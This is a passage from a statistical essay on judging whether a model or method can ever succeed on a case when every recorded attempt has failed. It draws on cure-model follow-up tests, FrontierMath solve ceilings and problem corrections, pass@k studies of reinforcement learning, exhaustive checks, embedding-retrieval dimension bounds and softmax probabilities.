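Xie and colleagues instead start from the assumption that follow-up was sufficient and test for evidence against it. They divide a period at the end of the study into two halves and extrapolate from the relapses in each. If the share of patients who have relapsed rises by four percentage points in the first half and two in the second, they project further rises of one point, half a point and so on, for a total of two points. A large predicted rise is evidence that the study ended too soon.

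Failing to find evidence that follow-up was too short may mean little in a small study. In one set of simulations where follow-up was too short and 30% of patients were cured, the test detected the short follow-up between 13% and 65% of the time with 400 patients, and at least 94% of the time with 1,800.

The extrapolation also assumes that late relapses become rare fairly quickly, which is not true of a power law. Applied to the curve 0.25 × k^(−0.03) between 500 and 1,000 attempts, it predicts that the unsolved share will settle at 19.9%, but the true limit is zero. The test would probably detect no problem, because 19.9% is so close to the 20.3% observed at 1,000 attempts.

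Yuen and Musta argue that the original condition is unrealistic even in medicine, because relapse after ten or twenty years may be very rare but not impossible. They call follow-up practically sufficient if an uncured patient's chance of relapsing after the study ends is below a chosen threshold, such as 1%. This is similar to replacing "s is zero" with "s is below ε".

The test assumes that relapses become steadily less frequent from near the end of the study onwards, and it requires a time after which relapse is practically impossible. Suppose 60% of patients are not cured, the study lasts ten years, and doctors are confident that no relapse occurs after year 20. If more than 1% of the uncured patients were still going to relapse when the study ended, they would all do so between years 10 and 20. Because the relapse rate is falling, it would have to be at least 0.06% of all patients per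 year at the end of the study. If the estimated rate is clearly lower, the tester concludes that follow-up was practically sufficient.

A success curve satisfies one of these assumptions automatically, because the expected gain from each further attempt never increases. The latest possible time is harder to supply. On the curve 0.25 × k^(−0.03), the thousandth attempt solves about 0.0006% of cases. With perfect data, a tester who assumed that no reachable case needs more than 2,000 attempts would call 1,000 attempts practically sufficient, but one who allowed for 10,000 would not. The second tester is right that 1,000 attempts are not enough, but neither could tell from those attempts which assumption to use.

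*A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-Up Time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) also estimates how much longer a study should run. It fits a model in which the relapse times of uncured patients follow a Weibull distribution, a flexible family of curves, and compares the fitted cured share with the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve. If the observed curve is still clearly above the fitted plateau, follow-up was too short. The model gives the time at which the remaining gap, or the share of uncured patients yet to relapse, will fall below a chosen tolerance. In the simplest Weibull model, with an average time to relapse of three years, only 1% of uncured patients would still be relapse-free after about 14 years.

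The calculation assumes that the fitted model holds for times nobody has observed. A Weibull curve eventually falls faster than any power law, so fitting one to a slow success curve would tend to misclassify very hard cases as unreachable.

### What doctors know that a success curve lacks

Doctors rarely have to rely on the plateau alone. They have biological reasons to expect that some patients are cured, since a patient with no remaining cancer cells cannot relapse. They have also followed earlier patients with the same type of cancer for decades, so they know roughly when late relapses become rare. They can compare long-term survivors' death rates with those of the general population, and no study needs to run longer than its patients live.

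From this, they know how long uncured patients might take to relapse. The equivalent for a method would be a lower limit on s that holds for every reachable case. If s were always either zero or at least 0.001, about 3,000 straight failures on a case would be enough to conclude, with a 5% error rate, that it was unreachable. The proof that trials cannot confirm zero would no longer apply, because it assumes that s can be positive but arbitrarily close to zero.

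Language models seldom have a useful lower limit on nonzero values of s, since an answer that needs a hundred particular tokens may have an s of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. The records officer testing her company's search tool has such a limit because she knows how her method chooses words. She picks them at random from a file of 4,000 words, so if even one of them would find the file, s is at least 1/4,000. About 12,000 failed searches would therefore justify concluding that s is zero.

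## Later successes on problems that models had never solved

Language models have solved many problems on which every earlier attempt had failed. Such a success proves that the problem has a solution. It proves that the earlier method had a positive success probability, s, only if neither the method nor the problem has changed, and usually at least one of them has. Two well-documented examples are the FrontierMath problems and a dispute about what training can add to a model.

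### A guessed ceiling for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level. Most answers are large integers or complicated exact expressions, so a model can hardly ever guess one correctly.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Epoch AI then added the other runs it had on file, from several companies' models, for a total of 127 runs. At least one model had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%), and none had solved the other 125.

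Epoch AI guessed where these figures would stop rising by looking at how much each doubling of the number of runs had added. For ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, four doublings added 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 percentage points. Each gain was about one point smaller than the last, which suggested further gains of three, two and one points, or six in total. GPT-5's gains had already fallen to 1.5 points, so Epoch AI expected it to gain less than one more point. Adding the two models' projected gains to 57% gave 64%. Allowing another six points for the remaining models gave 70%.

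The same four gains fit equally well with a pattern in which each is about 83% of the one before (6.9, 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 points). The later gains would then add up to about 20 points instead of six. To be cautious, Epoch AI assumed that all the extra successes would be on problems no model had yet solved, in which case ChatGPT Agent alone would take the total to 77%. The article calls its estimate guesswork and acknowledges that GPT-5's curve might keep rising very slowly without limit.

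### What a check of ten problems could show

Epoch AI also drew ten of the 125 unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times, and every run failed. The article concludes that there was no "gold mine" of problems that GPT-5 would solve in 100 more attempts.

Ten problems are too small a sample to rule out many successes. If 100 more runs on each of the 125 unsolved problems would have solved 31 of them, a random sample of ten would include none of those 31 about 5.1% of the time. If the number were 32, the chance would be 4.6%. At 95% confidence, then, 100 more runs on each problem could have solved as many as 31, which is a quarter of the unsolved problems and about 11% of the whole set.

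The evidence about each of the ten problems is also limited. They were drawn from problems on which 32 runs had already failed, so only the 100 new runs on each are fresh evidence. Those runs give an upper bound on s of about 3%.

Epoch AI acknowledges that such runs cannot distinguish an s of zero from a small one. In its example, a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. Then s is 1/1,024, and the model needs 709 runs for an even chance of at least one success. By the article's standard, such a problem is still within reach. But if all ten problems in the check had been like this, there would have been about a 38% chance that all 1,000 new runs failed. The result is therefore compatible with all ten being within reach.

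The same example shows why past failures don't reliably predict how the next model will do. If a new model gets each step right 80% of the time instead of 50%, s rises from 0.1% to about 11%, and 32 runs will include at least one success 97% of the time.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

Some of the failures were due to errors in the problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for errors in 10% as a precaution. With a ceiling of 70% on the share that models could solve, that left 20% of the problems likely to be out of reach for the models of the time.

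Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two errors found in January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader, and regrading the existing answers showed that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it. Another problem was worded incorrectly. Epoch AI corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two versions of GPT-5.2 then solved it. A public problem was also misstated, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written.

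In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the organisation corrected 123 problems in those tiers and removed five. Together these make up 128 of the original 300, or 43%, more than four times the share that the October estimate allowed for. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and seven removals, which left 43 problems in that tier, 41 of them private.

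The number of faulty problems, 128, is close to the 125 that no model had solved, but they are not necessarily the same problems. A model may work out what a badly worded question was meant to ask, and it may fail a sound problem because the problem is too hard.

The consultancy Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed much the same, as one would expect if the errors had lowered most models' scores by similar amounts. Before the correction, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 38% on Tiers 1–3. That result also includes false failures, because Epoch AI marked ten problems as incorrect after requests to the model's server kept failing.

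Digital Applied reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, which corresponds to 36 of the 41 private problems. Epoch AI had recorded 19% for Gemini 3 Pro on the original version. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, so the benchmark is a less independent test of its models than of its competitors' models.

### Why a zero disappears

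A record of zero successes can end because someone fixes the problem or the grader, because a new model tries the problem, or because the same model gets more attempts. Each cause implies something different about the value of s that produced the original record.

If regrading shows that an answer was correct, the recorded failure was an error. GPT-5 Pro's original answer to the misgraded Tier 4 problem was correct, so its s was already positive. Correcting a problem's wording, however, creates a new case. The earlier failures still hold for the old wording, and if no correct answer to that version could match the answer key, s may well have been zero for every method.

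When Claude Fable 5 solves a problem, this shows that the problem has a solution the grader accepts. But because a new model is a new method, it is little evidence about whether GPT-5 could ever have found a solution.

Changing a model's settings also makes it a new method, even if its name stays the same. GPT-5 scored 25% in an earlier run with a limit of 100,000 tokens, which it used up on 3% of the problems. It scored 29% when Epoch AI made the limit ten times larger. Some of that gain may be luck, but raising a token limit can lift s from exactly zero. The 32 runs were meant to use GPT-5's high reasoning setting, but a software bug made them use the medium one. According to the article, the ceiling for the high setting could be a few points higher.

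If the model, settings and problem stay the same, a later success proves that s was positive from the start. To find out which explanation applies to a given problem, a tester could regrade the old model's stored answers, run it on the corrected wording and then run it many more times. The January corrections included regrading for one problem and a rerun on the corrected wording for another.

Some researchers treat a pass rate of zero as a sign that the problem is faulty. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to screen programming tasks written by other language models. They discarded the 36.9% that it never solved, reasoning that a task on which such a capable model fails completely is probably ambiguous or incomplete. This policy is reasonable for building a training set, where losing some good tasks is acceptable, but it does not show that the discarded tasks were bad.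 A human audit of 150 tasks from the training set found 90% of them well defined, but it covered only tasks that were kept, so it cannot show how many of the discarded ones were merely hard.

FrontierMath's later history does not refute the claim of October 2025, which was about "today's models". Epoch AI estimated that those models would solve less than 70% of Tiers 1–3, however often anyone reran them. It did not claim that the remaining problems were unsolvable or that later models would fail on them. It cited a projection that models would score 70% in the first half of 2026, and proposed to track how much of the improvement came from problems that no model had solved before. Claude Fable 5's success on Tier 4 does not affect the estimate, which covered neither later models nor Tier 4. The correction matters more, because faulty wording or grading may have made the old models appear to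 fail on problems they could solve, and enough successes by those models could still refute the estimate.

### Does training only make existing solutions likelier?

Training a model is meant to raise s. In reinforcement learning with automatic grading, a model attempts many problems, a program grades each answer, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more probable. Researchers call the model before this training the *base model*.

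Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already produce, and does not give it new reasoning abilities. Their main evidence was pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, a large base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

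A base model might reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its rarest successes. In a set of school mathematics questions, the base model answered 25 correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct attempt contained valid reasoning.

This is good evidence about the questions the base model solved. One sound solution in a thousand attempts proves that s was positive before training, so training cannot have created the ability to solve that question from nothing. The same evidence is much weaker support for the claim that the base model limits what training can achieve, because that claim requires s to be zero on the questions the model never solved and to stay zero through training.

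Yue and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. They note that even a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. A claim about what a model "could already produce" therefore needs a practical limit on attempts, and they point out that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024.

Wu and colleagues, whose notation for observed and probable success came up earlier, analyse an idealised form of this training. It gives every correct answer m times as much weight as before, relative to the wrong ones, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The new success probability is

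m × s / (1 − s + m × s).

If m is 1,000, an s of one in a thousand rises to about one half. Under this formula, training can never raise s from zero, and it can never reduce s. Real training does not follow the formula exactly, because it appears to have reduced s on many questions.

### Counting gains and losses question by question

An average score can hide which questions a model starts or stops solving after training. Wu and colleagues therefore compared models' results on each question before and after training. They define a model's *empirical support* as the set of questions it solves at least once, given a stated number of attempts, settings and grader. The following counts cover mathematics, science, coding, logic and factual questions, with between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts at each question.

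| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Two batches of answers from one unchanged model would also differ, because the model will often solve a question with an s of about 1/n in one batch of n attempts and not in the other. Such luck should produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL-1.5B-v2's 48 gains and 175 losses are far too uneven to be luck, so training must have lowered s on many questions. Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B's 16 gains and 23 losses could easily be luck.

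If the grader was right, the base model had a positive s on each of the 175 lost questions. After training, s may be zero on some of them, or it may just be too small to have produced a success in a few thousand attempts. For the 48 gained questions, the same uncertainty applies to the base model's s. Nine of these are mathematics questions, and the base model failed at least 4,096 times on each. Those failures put its s on each question below about 0.07% at 95% confidence, but they don't show that s was zero.

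Some of these zeros could be exact. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both sampled only from the most likely tokens, those that together make up 95% of the probability. This can make s exactly zero, and training can then raise it by making an excluded token more likely. The counts cannot show whether this happened, or on which questions.

Wu and colleagues had models attempt some puzzles as many as 16,384 times each. On a set of dice problems, the base model had solved none after four attempts each, 46% after 512 and 48% after 1,024. It had solved all of them after 8,192, although the results at 1,024 might have suggested that about half were beyond it. On another task, boxnet, the base model had solved 34.5% after 16,384 attempts, against 49.2% for the trained model, and both figures were still rising.

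However, the late rise on the dice problems is surprisingly steep, because a fixed method's expected gain from each further attempt never increases. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 attempts added 6 percentage points to the share of dice problems solved, so the next 2,048 attempts should have added at most about 12, but they added 32. A graph-colouring task jumped similarly, from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 76% at 2,048, after gaining four points over the previous 512. Luck may account for some of this if the sets are small. A change of settings or grading between batches would also explain it, and then more attempts would not be the only reason those zeros disappeared.

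Training can flatten a success curve. On the leg_counting task, the trained model solved 28% of the questions in one attempt, 30% in two, and still only 30% in 1,024. The base model started at 4% and reached 40%. A tester who saw only the trained model's curve might have thought that a model of this size could not solve the other 70%, although the base model solved some of them.

Other kinds of training may lose less. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of example solutions. With 256 attempts per question, imitation gained at least as many questions as it lost on all six test sets, while reinforcement learning lost more than it gained on four of them. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger model's solutions, so their argument applies only to reinforcement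 learning in its present form.

### Training on tasks with no recorded success

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the claim directly on tasks that the base model had never solved. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the sequence of colours on the tape each one carries. The model must write the factory as a program in a language the researchers invented, so it cannot have seen solutions before. In one family of tasks, the program must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given pattern. The base model, Qwen3-4B, made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems and solved none of them.

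Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, because a program earned a reward only if it passed every test and no program did. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, rewarding a program for the share of tests it passed. This helped for about 100 training steps, but then progress stalled with complete solutions still extremely rare. They went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose sharply, and by the end it solved the whole family of problems.

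The 12,800 failures before training limit the average s over the test problems to about 0.02%. An average of 0.01% is consistent with that limit, so the experiment does not prove that training raised s from exactly zero. It does show that training can succeed even when a model has had no successes in 128 attempts. Performance stayed flat for so long that anyone who stopped training after 400 steps would have recorded a failure.

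Partial credit did not always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria tasks, the model passed more of the individual tests but never produced a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also tried training the model on easier tasks first, instead of giving partial credit. Practice on other pattern-matching tasks led to near-complete success on the original family, but practice on tasks of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary digits did not.

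*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training stalls on problems that a model never solves. A widely used algorithm has the model attempt each problem several times, then makes the attempts that scored above average more probable. If every attempt fails, they all score zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

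The researchers sampled each problem 256 times to find those that the model solved rarely or never, and chose 20 near the limit of its ability. They then trained the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to these 20 before starting reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, the average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than the base models' average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

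If a model fails a problem 256 times, s may still be as high as 1.2%, so the base models might have solved some of these problems with a few thousand more attempts. The teacher's solutions also contain information that the base models may not have had. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether s was zero before training, but it shows that pass@256 is not a limit on what a model can learn.

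### How rare a success can training build on?

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if a model never succeeds during training, but a training run can include far more attempts than a test, so a model that failed every attempt in the test may still succeed in training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes reinforcement learning needs.

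The researchers trained very small language models from scratch on a text game. A key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice. Because the researchers wrote all the training games, they could make the switch to the hammer as rare as they liked. They also calculated the chance of a winning switch largely from the model's probabilities for each action. Direct sampling would almost never have shown them the rarest switches, which have a probability of about one in 100,000 at each decision.

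If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a group of N attempts has a 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ chance of containing at least one success. Adding up these chances over all the groups in a training run gives the expected number of successful groups. About one run in ten learned to switch when this number was 10, about half when it was 35, and about nine in ten when it was 80.

The number of groups needed therefore rises steeply as s falls. With groups of 16, reaching an expected 35 successful groups takes about 240 groups when s is 1% and about 22,000 when s is 0.01%. If s is zero, the expected number of successful groups stays at zero however long training lasts.

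At one level of rarity, the switch appeared in only one of 232 relevant decisions in the example games. None of the 30 runs with the standard budget learned it. At this level and below, training made the switch even less likely. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave 20 runs four or eight times the standard budget. Their formula predicted that 15.1 of these would learn to switch, and 15 did. Someone who had seen only the first 30 runs might reasonably have called the switch unlearnable.

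The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. Other learning rates and algorithms moved it, sometimes by a factor of two or three. The largest model had only 85 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial system has. With a larger model and an ordinary mathematics problem, nobody can add up the probabilities of all the correct answers this way, so a researcher who sees no successes has to guess whether a bigger training budget would be worth the money.

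## Proofs, exhaustive checks and other knowledge of how a method works

A chess bishop that starts on a light square will never reach a dark one, because every diagonal step leads to a square of the same colour. This reasoning covers any number of moves, but random trials can't prove the same result, however many are run. If a tester runs a million trials of ten random moves each from a light square, and the bishop never ends on a dark one, her 95% upper bound on s is still about three in a million.

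Trials alone cannot confirm that s is zero, because s could always be positive but too small to detect. The argument about colours rules out every positive value. Other kinds of knowledge rule out only the smallest positive values, and a finite number of trials can then test for the rest.

### Deterministic methods and limited randomness

If a tester knows that a method is deterministic, one correctly graded failure shows that it will never succeed on that case. She can't assume that a language model is deterministic, even at temperature zero.

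Some randomised methods use only a little randomness. Suppose a program makes all its random choices from 20 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. On a given case it can run in only 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different ways, so if any of them succeeds, s is at least 2⁻²⁰. A tester who can set the bits can try every combination and calculate s exactly. If she can't set them, about 3.1 million failures in a row are enough to conclude that s is zero, with a 5% error rate.

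Many programs calculate all their random choices from a single starting number called a *seed*. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion different runs. If each took ten seconds, 10,000 machines could complete them all in about 50 days. With a 64-bit seed, completing every run would take about 585,000 years, even at a million runs per second.

### Checking every case up to a given size

If a method is deterministic and the set of cases is finite, a tester can run every case once and know exactly which ones the method handles. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) does this for simple tasks. It defines a model's *zero-error horizon* as the largest size up to which the model answers every case correctly. The definition requires a fixed model, a fixed prompt wording and greedy decoding (a temperature of zero). The test goes through the sizes in increasing order and stops at the first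 one with an error.

| Task for GPT-5.2 | Measure of size | Horizon | An error at the next size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two numbers | Larger number | 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,314 (correct: 10,414) |
| Odd or even number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s | Length | 4 | "Odd" for 11000 |
| Whether parentheses balance | Length | 10 | "Yes" for a string of 11 |
| Fewest colours needed for a network | Number of nodes | 4 | 3 for a network that needs 2 |

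The multiplication result covers 15,876 products. Checking all of them matters because random samples can easily miss an isolated error. If 127 × 82 were the only mistake among the 16,129 products up to 127 × 127, a random sample of 1,000 would miss it about 94% of the time.

A model's horizon is weak evidence about larger cases because one error ends it, even if the model gets nearly everything else right. Qwen2.5-72B has a multiplication horizon of 42, but it answers 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 correctly. Correct answers up to one size also don't guarantee correct answers at the next. Mathematicians know that long multiplication works for numbers of any length because they can prove that each step is right, whatever came before it, but nobody has such a proof for GPT-5.2.

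Even within the horizon, the result holds only for the prompt that Sato used. Across five wordings of the prompt, the horizon of Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 26 to 43. Sato recommends testing several prompts and using the lowest horizon in safety-critical work. If the model's answers vary between runs, one correct answer proves that s is positive on that product, but not that s is 1.

Computing time limits this approach too. There are only 30 strings of 0s and 1s with up to four characters, but about 2.2 trillion with up to 40. Sato found ways to make the checks up to ten times faster, which would add only three or four characters to the longest string a tester could check in the same time.

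Sato was looking for regions without errors, but the same procedure can show that a method fails throughout a region. If a deterministic method fails on every case in a finite set, it will never succeed on any of them. A tester can also show that no method can solve a case by checking every possible answer. For example, a program can combine the numbers 1, 1, 2 and 3 by ordinary arithmetic in at most 3,888 ways, and the largest result is 12, so no method can make 24 from them.

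### A theorem about search by embedding

A theorem can cover an unlimited range of cases and every way of training a system, whereas an exhaustive check covers only the cases tested. The best-known recent example concerns *embeddings*, the fixed-length lists of numbers that many search systems use to represent documents and queries. To score a document, the system multiplies each number in the document's list by the number in the same position in the query's list, then adds up the products. It returns the k documents with the highest scores. Most systems scale the lists so that each one represents a point on a sphere, and documents nearer to the query get higher scores. The number of entries in each list is the *dimension*, d.

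With two dimensions, the sphere is a circle. If four documents are at its north, east, south and west, a query can return north and east together but never north and south, because east or west is always nearer to the query than one of them. Wherever the documents are on the circle, the two nearest to any point are always neighbours, so queries can return at most four of the six pairs. Like the argument about the bishop, this one needs no trials, and no amount of training can make the remaining pairs reachable.

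*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, by Orion Weller and colleagues, proves a similar limit for any number of dimensions. The proof concerns a collection of n documents in which, for every set of k documents, some query must return exactly that set. Each wanted document must also score at least 2γ higher than each unwanted one, where γ is a positive number.

The proof compares the queries for two different sets. Some document A belongs only to the first set, and some document B belongs only to the second. The first query must score A above B by at least 2γ, and the second must do the reverse. This is possible only if the two queries are at least 2γ apart. One can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around each query without any overlaps, and all the balls fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the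 power d, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ small ones. Hence

number of possible sets of k documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ.

With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to retrieve every pair, 425 to retrieve every set of 100, and 3,296 to retrieve every set of 1,000. With ten million documents, retrieving every set of 1,000 takes at least 4,257 dimensions, more than the roughly 4,096 in the largest embeddings used in research.

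These figures depend on the required gap. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes a construction by the mathematician David Gale that needs only 2k dimensions, however many documents there are. For pairs, document number t gets the four numbers t, t², t³ and t⁴. The query for documents 3 and 7 comes from (t − 3)²(t − 7)², which is zero for those two and positive for all the others. The query consists of the coefficients of t, t², t³ and t⁴ when this expression is multiplied out, with their signs reversed. Documents 3 and 7 then score 441, and every other document scores less.

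Scaling the lists to fit on a sphere takes one more dimension and makes the gaps tiny. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculated a guaranteed margin for this kind of construction, which is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ for pairs from a million documents in five dimensions. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding errors would be far larger than this margin.

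Even with perfect arithmetic, retrieving every set of k documents takes at least 2k dimensions once the collection has more than 3k documents, according to earlier results that Bangachev and colleagues cite. So in any collection of 1,540 or more documents, there is at least one set of 513 that a system with 1,024 dimensions cannot return. Bangachev and colleagues prove that the dimension needed for the widest possible gaps grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. This helps explain why systems with about 1,000 dimensions work well on huge collections when users want only a few documents at a time.

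The theorem can prove that some case in a collection is unreachable, which trials can never do, but it does not identify the case. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which kinds of combinations a given system will miss.

### Failures that the theorem does not explain

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset called LIMIT to test real systems. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?" Exactly two documents answer each query, and all the answers come from the same 46 documents. Those 46 documents form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

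The best system that used one embedding per document placed only 3% of the correct documents in its top two results and 19% in its top 100. BM25, an older method that matches words, placed 86% in the top two. On a smaller version of the test with only the 46 relevant documents, the best embedding system reached 54%. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given those 46 documents.

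The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because the embeddings had far more dimensions than the small version needs. Weller and colleagues set aside language and had a computer adjust the numbers in the embeddings directly until every pair of the 46 documents was retrievable. Twelve dimensions were enough, and the tested systems had up to 4,096.

Weller and colleagues repeated the experiment with more documents and recorded when the optimiser stopped finding a solution. In five dimensions it failed at 14 documents, although Gale's construction proves that a solution exists for any number. A failed search by an optimiser is therefore no better evidence of impossibility than other failures. Weller and colleagues extrapolated from such failures in small dimensions that 1,024 dimensions would suffice for about 4 million documents. That figure depends on their optimiser as much as on the limits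 of embeddings. Bangachev and colleagues found solutions in much smaller dimensions by using a different training objective.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two possible causes of failure on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept a system's document embeddings fixed and, for each query, calculated a query embedding (a list of numbers) to rank the right documents as high as possible. If the calculated embedding puts all the right documents on top, that proves the document embeddings are good enough for that query. On nearly all the datasets, the calculated embeddings achieved a recall (the share of the right documents found) of at least 95%. The systems' own query embeddings rarely exceeded 50%.

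Extra training on LIMIT did not close this gap. One model learned to answer the training queries perfectly, but its recall on new queries was only 7%, even though the same 46 documents answered both sets. A system that uses several embeddings per document reached 99.8% on the new queries. A trained system may therefore have an s of exactly zero on many LIMIT queries, because it is normally deterministic and returns the wrong documents. But the failure comes from how the system translates queries into numbers, and better training might fix that.

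Better training may not always be practical. Wikum and colleagues constructed an artificial search task that a small neural network could perform perfectly with the right settings. They proved that any training procedure that learns from the data only through approximate averages would need exponentially many of them to do noticeably better than chance. The result covers all such procedures, including ones nobody has tried yet, but it may not apply to real searches.

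### When a language model's chance is exactly zero

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on,

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

Since e raised to any finite power is positive, every permitted output has a positive probability, and the range of the scores limits how small that probability can be. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and no score is more than 40 below the highest, each token has a probability of at least 4 × 10⁻²³. A 100-token answer then has a probability of at least 10⁻²²³⁸, so s is at least this large for any case with an acceptable answer of that length. In principle, a tester could use this limit to confirm that s is zero, but she would need more than 10²²³⁷ failed trials.

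Many settings replace these tiny probabilities with exact zeros. Suppose four tokens could come next, with probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. Greedy decoding always takes the first. Software that keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches at least 95% would keep the first two and discard the rest, so it could not produce an answer that needs the third token at this point. Success on the case is impossible only if every acceptable answer needs a discarded token somewhere, which is hard to establish when the answer could take many forms. If the software kept just two tokens at each of 100 steps, a tester would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible outputs to check.

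Rounding can also make a token's probability exactly zero. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of zero. In one common 16-bit format, a difference of about 17 is enough.

A short seed has a similar effect. Suppose softmax gives the only acceptable answer a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the software calculates all its random choices from a 32-bit seed. The chance that any of the 4.3 billion possible seeds leads to that answer is about 3 × 10⁻²¹, so the true value of s is almost certainly zero, even though the softmax formula gives a positive probability.

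Whether a case is strictly unreachable can therefore depend on the number format or the length of the seed, even though no user would notice the difference between a probability of zero and one of 10⁻³⁰. This is a practical reason to use a positive threshold ε instead of zero, as Wu and colleagues do.

A tester can choose ε based on how many attempts people will ever make. If a model's users will make a trillion attempts in total and s is below 10⁻¹⁵, the chance that any attempt succeeds is below 0.1%. Confirming that bound by counting failures would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ of them, so the tester needs another way to estimate s.

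### Estimating chances too small to count

A tester who can see a model's probabilities can sometimes calculate s without any trials. For example, if the model must answer a multiple-choice question with only a single letter, one calculation gives the probability of each letter.

For longer answers, she can take one known solution and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. This product is a lower limit on s, since other correct answers can only add to it, though it may be useless as an estimate of s. It can still prove that a case is reachable, even if successes are too rare to ever observe by running the model.

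Figures from Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem. They measured how likely a base model was to produce solutions that Claude Sonnet 4 had written to questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They used *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. On questions that the base model had solved but its trained version had not, the perplexity was 1.70, which gives a 1,000-token solution a probability of about 10⁻²³⁰. Yet the base model had solved those questions within a few thousand attempts, so almost all of its chance of success must have come from other solutions. On questions that neither model had solved, the perplexity was 8.76. Those solutions were much less likely, but this doesn't show how small s was.

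Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used output probabilities to predict failures that a small test would miss. They calculated how likely a model was to give a particular harmful reply to each of a set of requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability is likely to be higher still in a larger set. Jones and colleagues transformed the ten highest probabilities in a test set so that they should fall roughly on a straight line, then extended the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

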